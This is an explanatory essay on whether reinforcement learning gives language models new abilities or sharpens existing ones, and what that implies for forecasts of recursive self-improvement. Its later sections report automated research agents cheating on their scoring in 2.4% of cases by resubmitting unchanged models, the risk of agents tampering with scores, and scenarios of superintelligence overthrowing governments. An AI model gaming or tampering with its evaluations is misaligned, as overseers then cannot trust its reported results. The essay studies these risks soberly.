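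This fits the controlled experiments, in which reinforcement learning was better at teaching models to combine skills than at creating basic ones. But pretraining on a large amount of mathematics, rather than reinforcement learning, could have taught these systems to combine ideas.

### Search, tools and people

A trained system also differs from its base model in how people use it. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, is an extreme case. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a proof that the equations can break down in finite time, which settled a question open for roughly 90 years. According to *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached a proposed solution after 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is 880,000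 agent-hours, or about a century of work by one agent.

The attempts also built on each other. Groups of agents tried different versions of the problem, and OpenAI fed an intermediate result about a related set of equations back into the search. Codex, the company's coding agent, combined the groups' findings. A base model making the same number of independent attempts wouldn't have had these advantages.

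The October results needed much less search. The average one used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to 1 to 20 million tokens, which they say is too little to have run 10,000 agents on each problem. However, the zeta-function result didn't come from the standard procedure and probably took far more computing power.

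Even three hours is a lot compared with the small-model tests, where an answer could rarely exceed 32,768 tokens. A run of 1 to 20 million tokens is as long as 30 to 600 answers of that length. It can contain hundreds of failed attempts, checks and fresh starts and still count as one sample. A fair test of what training added would have to give the base model the same total number of tokens.

The model also built on its own results. Four other manuscripts in the release cite the zeta-function paper, and the one on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers relies on two other new results. That problem asks whether any algorithm can determine which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Text from one run can therefore help in a later run without any change to the model's weights.

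The same model scored about 30 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup, a rare measurement of how much the setup matters. Training can't account for that gain. The rise from March to November is also between different models, which may differ in pretraining and size as well as in reinforcement learning.

Human guidance is another possible source of the gains. Alpöge says he steered Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and that Claude then went well beyond what he could have done. Most of the October results involved less guidance, because the model usually got one prompt and worked alone. Someone still had to choose the problems and write the prompts, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

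### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and other disclosures

*DeepSeek-R1* reported an early large-scale comparison in 2025. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, using GRPO and no worked reasoning examples. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scored 77.9% pass@1 on AIME 2024, up from 15.6% for the base model, according to the *Nature* version of the report. The run took 10,400 steps of 512 samples each, or about 5.3 million samples, so it could have found solutions that the base model produced only once in 100,000 tries.

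These scores are consistent with both views, because pass@1 doesn't show whether the base model solved most of the problems occasionally or a few of them every time. In the first case, training would only have made the model more reliable, while in the second, most of the gain would come from problems it couldn't solve before.

DeepSeek also reported that R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training and that it began to correct itself. However, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote such self-corrections before any reinforcement learning. Training evidently made them more common, and may also have made them more useful.

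The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 101,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, roughly 4% of the 2.66 million hours spent pretraining the base model. Other developers soon spent a much larger share. In July 2025, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". A run of that size can draw far more samples and learn from much rarer successes, so the limits found in runs of a few hundred steps may not apply to it. OpenAI estimates the computing power its model used on the October problems, but it didn't disclose in its announcement how much it used to train the model or how that training worked.

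Pretraining data may also contain the results of earlier reinforcement learning. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that earlier Qwen models, including ones specialised in maths and code, generated trillions of tokens of training text for Qwen3. DeepSeek acknowledged that web pages in its pretraining data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

This complicates every comparison with a recent base model. Suppose one generation learns a new method through reinforcement learning, and its solutions become part of the next generation's pretraining text. The next base model would then know the method before its own reinforcement learning began. If it caught up with its trained version at large k, reinforcement learning would appear to have added nothing, even though the method first came from reinforcement learning. The same text could also contain methods that people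 wrote down long ago, so we couldn't tell where the method came from just because the two curves crossed.

### Two readings of the record

On one reading, the new systems are very strong base models that training has sharpened well. Pretraining gave them most of published mathematics and some ability to combine it. Reinforcement learning then made good choices more frequent, while long answers, tools and search gave them many more chances to succeed. This reading would extend the pattern from the small-model tests, where base models often caught up with the trained ones given enough samples. It also fits the new proofs' heavy reliance on known methods.

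On the other reading, reinforcement learning built abilities that the base models lacked, especially keeping a long investigation on course. Published papers mostly present the finished argument and leave out the failed attempts, so pretraining text contains few examples of someone working through millions of tokens of dead ends. A model gets that experience by practising on long problems with a reliable verifier. In the controlled experiments, models also learned to build longer combinations than any they had practised.

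The two readings are harder to tell apart for long proofs than for short ones because the success rates of the steps multiply, as in the earlier four-step problem. If a proof takes 100 decisions and training raises the accuracy of each from 50% to 99%, the chance of getting them all right rises from about one in 10³⁰ to 37%. Each decision has only been sharpened, since the base model already made the right choice half the time, but the trained model can now find a whole proof that the base model would almost never have found.

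Search could have a similar effect without training if it had a reliable check after every decision. Research rarely provides such a check, because a bad idea may not fail until much later. The trained model's advantage is therefore likely to be greatest where it has to judge an unfinished argument for itself. It seems more likely that pretraining supplied most of the mathematics and reinforcement learning supplied much of the ability to use it over millions of tokens. This is an inference from small models and the nature of published text, and no laboratory has released the measurements that would confirm it.

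### Measurements that could separate them

The most useful missing measurement is how often each base model solves the problems its trained version solved. The October problems with complete Lean proofs would suit this well, because Lean can check every attempt. The base model would need the same tools and the same total number of tokens as the trained one. It would also need a little fine-tuning on how to use the tools, or it might fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

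Repeating the test on versions saved during reinforcement learning would show when each problem became solvable. If the base model occasionally solved most of the problems and the success rate then rose steadily, sharpening would explain most of the gain. If thousands of attempts by the base model all failed, and successes across a family of problems appeared partway through training, as they did with the Manufactoria puzzles, that would be strong evidence that reinforcement learning had created a new ability.

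A large laboratory could afford such a test. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each October result cost $100 to $1,000. At that price, a hundred attempts at each of 50 problems would cost $500,000 to $5 million. Thousands of attempts per problem would cost proportionally more, so a laboratory could start with the problems the trained model found easiest.

Repeating the same test without tools, and then without search, would separate their contributions from that of the weights. Publishing every prompt and failed attempt would help outsiders judge the role of human guidance. OpenAI has released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

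Separating the effects of reinforcement learning from those of pretraining also requires knowing where the pretraining text came from. A developer could exclude nearly all text by earlier reinforcement-trained models by pretraining a large model only on text from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The developer could then give the model a long run of reinforcement learning. If the trained model reliably solved families of problems on which its base model had failed thousands of times, its new abilities couldn't have come from an earlier model's training.

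## What the answer implies for forecasts of recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI that helps build better AI, which then does the same. Forecasts of it often conflate two loops. In the first, a model trains on its own samples, as in the experiments described so far. In the second, AI systems do the research that leads to the next model, including writing code, running experiments, choosing training data and deciding what to try next.

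Even if self-training never enabled a model to solve new problems, that alone would not cap recursive self-improvement, because automated researchers could change things that self-training leaves fixed. They could improve the pretraining data to give the next base model wider coverage, design a network that learns more from the same text, or build a verifier for a kind of task that had none.

Cheaper computing would help too, because the problems a model can solve depend partly on how many samples a developer can afford. If a model solves a problem once in a million tries, 10,000 samples have about a 1% chance of including a solution. If automated researchers made sampling a hundred times cheaper, the same money would buy a million samples, and the chance would rise to 63%.

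A limit on what self-training can add would probably slow recursive self-improvement. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base took far more chip-hours than the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1-Zero. If every new set of abilities required another pretraining run, each round of improvement would take longer and leave less hardware for experiments.

Self-training that only sharpens existing abilities can still speed up research. A model that designs a useful experiment once in twenty tries isn't much help when each try takes a day of computing. If training raised that to sixteen in twenty, the model would be a useful researcher, even though it could have produced all of those designs before the training.

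In practice, there is no sharp boundary between the two loops. Yang and colleagues rank training methods on five levels by how much people still have to supply. At the first level, people judge individual answers. At the second, a reusable checker replaces them. At the third, the rewards need no human evaluation, and at the fourth, the system also creates its own tasks. At the fifth, which they call idealised, the model, its rewards, its tasks and its practice environments all develop together, so the system would be doing part of the research itself.

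### A fixed stock of problems or a growing one

If self-training only sharpens existing abilities, the base model determines which problems the trained model can solve. Each round of training moves pass@1 closer to the base model's pass@k, so less is left to gain. Once the gap has closed, further progress needs a new base model, outside data or new tasks.

Sharpening existing abilities can improve a model's scores a lot. In the olympiad training run by Yue and colleagues, perfect sharpening would have added 59 points to pass@1 on held-out problems, and the run added 18. A laboratory could therefore report large gains for some time without giving its model new abilities. A forecaster who extended that trend much beyond the base model's pass@256 would be wrong, although drawing more samples would raise this ceiling somewhat.

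If self-training extends a model's reach, learning to solve one problem may give the model a skill that brings others within reach, and it can learn from those in the next round. How much it learns this way depends on R, the average number of problems that become reachable for each problem it learns. The table shows the total learned if the model learns 100 problems in the first round and then masters every newly reachable problem in the following round.

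| Rounds | R = 0.6 | R = 1.2 | R starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 160 | 220 | 220 |
| 3 | 196 | 364 | 352 |
| 5 | 231 | 744 | 603 |
| 10 | 248 | 2,596 | 832 |
| Eventually | 250 | No limit | 835 |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real system. Pure sharpening corresponds to R = 0. With R = 0.6, every round makes new problems reachable, but the total never exceeds 100 / (1 − 0.6) = 250, so extending reach is not enough for runaway growth. With R = 1.2, the total passes 2,500 by the tenth round.

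The last column may be the most realistic, because there is no reason to expect R to stay constant. It would fall if the remaining problems needed skills that had little in common, or if the verifier became less reliable as the problems got harder. In the loops that used the model's own vote, gains peaked within about five rounds. The first three rounds look nearly the same whether R stays at 1.2 or falls, so a forecaster can't tell from a short run of good results which case applies.

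R also counts every problem equally. A model can make thousands of contrived theorems reachable without getting better at anything people want, so a high R matters only if the newly reachable problems are useful to solve.

### What the models of an intelligence explosion assume

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI capabilities grow very quickly on a fixed amount of hardware because AI is improving AI software. Forecasts of such an explosion differ in how much they depend on self-training.

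*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, depends quite directly on the answer. Its fictional AI company advances partly through iterated distillation and amplification, which repeats two steps. In the amplification step, the company uses more computing power on each task, for example by letting the model think longer or running many copies at once, to get better answers than the model gives quickly. In the distillation step, it trains the model to produce those better answers quickly, so the teacher is a slower version of the same model. The Hex program and AlphaGo Zero improved in much the same way, with tree search as the amplifier.

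The method depends on amplification finding answers the model would almost never produce alone. If amplification is only best-of-n sampling, the exploration bottleneck still applies to problems the model almost never solves. Getting further requires attempts that build on each other, as those of OpenAI's agents did in their work on the Navier–Stokes equations. The method also needs a way to recognise better answers on tasks without an exact check.

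In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson and Eth assume that better software lets the same chips do more research, but that each further improvement is harder to find. If doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency, progress speeds up; otherwise it slows down. This threshold plays the same role as R = 1 in the toy example. But their ratio covers every kind of software improvement, so a low R for self-training could coexist with a high return on research as a whole.

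Another model, the AI Futures Model, gives a large role to research taste, the skill of choosing problems and experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of that skill on eight machine-learning tasks. The AI model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run had 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts did the same job with the same coding system, and the best human attempt at each task was the baseline.

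The score for taste is how much computing time a researcher saves. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

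Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Model, a substitution they call naive, and assumed that the recent trend would continue. The probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in research taste are enough to keep progress accelerating, rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

The same runs were also scored on the quality of the final result, regardless of how quickly the model reached it. By that measure, performance doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. The forecast uses only the faster trend, in which performance doubles every three months. That trend implies a 16-fold increase over a year, while the slower one implies less than a twofold increase. The models are rapidly getting faster at matching results that experts can reach, but their lead in the quality of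 the final result is growing much more slowly. This resembles the gap between pass@1 and reach, although both trends measure research results and don't directly show how the models learned to produce them.

### How much faster research already goes

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured the research loop more directly. A small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

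The estimate is rough. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the team agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

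METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

A doubled pace is compatible with either answer about self-training, because benchmark scores rise both when a model becomes more reliable at what it could already do and when it learns something new. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where reinforcement learning has its best verifiers. If sharpening produced most of the gain, the pace on those tasks would eventually slow unless new base models kept adding abilities to sharpen. But Anthropic keeps training new base models, so outsiders might never see the slowdown.

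### Patel, Erdil and Kapoor

Dwarkesh Patel shortened his AI timeline in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

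Patel's argument starts from the speed-up that companies already report. Besides METR's estimate, he cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work by August, up from under 1% in February. He then treats mathematics as a preview of what AI could do in AI research. AI systems have solved hundreds of well-defined mathematical problems by combining persistence with knowledge of many neighbouring fields. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that they have shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He adds that AI research needs it even less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient or the model smarter.

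On Patel's account, models that are very good at well-defined research would find better learning methods, and those methods would make the next models more capable in general. This doesn't require self-training to create new abilities, so it is consistent with his earlier essay on how little information verdicts carry.

The weak point in forecasts of recursive self-improvement is the assumption that AI research is well defined enough for models to improve at it. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures a model can't cheat. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as a pretrained model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen and how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. He also reports a study of datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026, which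 found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

That finding helps his case, because filtering can be automated and its results scored with a test. Synthetic text supports his case less clearly. If a stronger model wrote the text, the gain came from distillation, and the leading model has no stronger model to learn from. It would have to train on its own text, and whether that creates new abilities is unresolved.

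Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he describes a "software-only singularity", in which computing power and non-synthetic data stay roughly fixed. Better AI uses them more efficiently to make still better AI, and this feedback continues through many orders of magnitude before it fades. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify giving this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

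Erdil still expects AI to improve quickly. He thinks that by the end of 2027 it will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But in terms of the toy example, he doubts that R will stay above 1 for long enough. The question about self-training matters more under his definition than it does for AI research in general, because his definition allows no new human data or hardware. Progress then has to come from better algorithms or from what the models write themselves. If training on their own text only sharpens existing abilities, nearly all the progress has to come from better algorithms.

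Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He thinks faster research will then remove current weaknesses, such as how much data models need to learn. On this view, the limits on today's self-training are another problem for automated researchers to solve. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

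Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with the fastest forecasts on different grounds. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects on society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They don't see this as a reason to dismiss AI, and want to find out whether testing can go faster too.

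They also question the evidence for recursive self-improvement. They see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks where success is easy to verify, which most tests of it use, and performance on open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, and it needs repeating often. The argument about institutions doesn't depend on the test's outcome, since slow clinical trials would delay the benefits of even a very capable system.

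### Research with a score and research without one

Patel agrees with Kapoor and colleagues that AI does best where it can check its work, but they disagree about how much of AI research allows this. Unlike a model judging its own answers, AI research gets outside information from experiments, but an experiment helps only if somebody can tell whether it succeeded.

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers show what AI agents can do when there is a good way to score their work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents worked on ten measurable faults, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and modified open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research,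 proposed training methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time and shared their scores.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The rules barred training on text from the agents or any stronger model, and 74% of the 1,601 methods used the small model's own outputs. The agents in this study were therefore mostly redesigning how the small model trains on its own outputs. Sharpening may be enough to fix these faults. For example, a sycophantic model can often already give the honest answer, so training only has to make it do so more often.

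Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results. Their score was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. The comparison is therefore better evidence that making many scored attempts helps than that the agents had better ideas.

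In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already had some training with alignment-relevant data, and the audit covered only those ten faults. Still, the test is a small working example of one model helping to build a stronger successor.

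Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported relied on cheating, but they warn that an agent that pursued reward more strongly could tamper with the scoring.

Results are much weaker where there is no score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them and discussed their disagreements. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which the researchers were confident about which proposal was better, and estimate that another human researcher would agree with those judgments 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

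With 92 pairs, the margin of error on that 60% is about ten points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance.

Other tests of taste give conflicting results about what the models lack. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in the same fields in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions those fields took than at choosing concrete approaches. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found nearly the reverse in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

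The difference may come partly from the standard of comparison, since one study compared models with whole research communities and the other with a single scholar. Feedback probably matters too. In *TasteVal*, where models beat the experts, the models saw the result of each experiment before designing the next, whereas in *IdeaTaste* they had to commit to an approach on paper. A company that can run thousands of small experiments may not need a model that can judge approaches before testing them. It would need that judgement for decisions that are expensive to test, such as which method to use in a training run that takes months.

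People also still have to decide what to measure. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that AI can take over "number-go-up" tasks, where anyone can check the score, freeing researchers to design new measures and interpret surprising results. This would speed up research a good deal, but research would still depend on people, who could become the slowest part of the process.

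If AI takes over the hard-to-check work as well, mistakes may go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a research programme in which each AI system helps to align its successor. Even if no system sabotages the work, the results could look convincing but contain systematic errors that both people and AI miss. The self-training loops that relied on a majority vote had a similar weakness, because most of a model's samples can give the same wrong answer.

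Companies can check some kinds of research much more easily than others. A gain in training efficiency shows up in a test within days, while a safety problem may appear only after an agent has worked on its own for a long time. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that automated alignment research will keep improving but fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.
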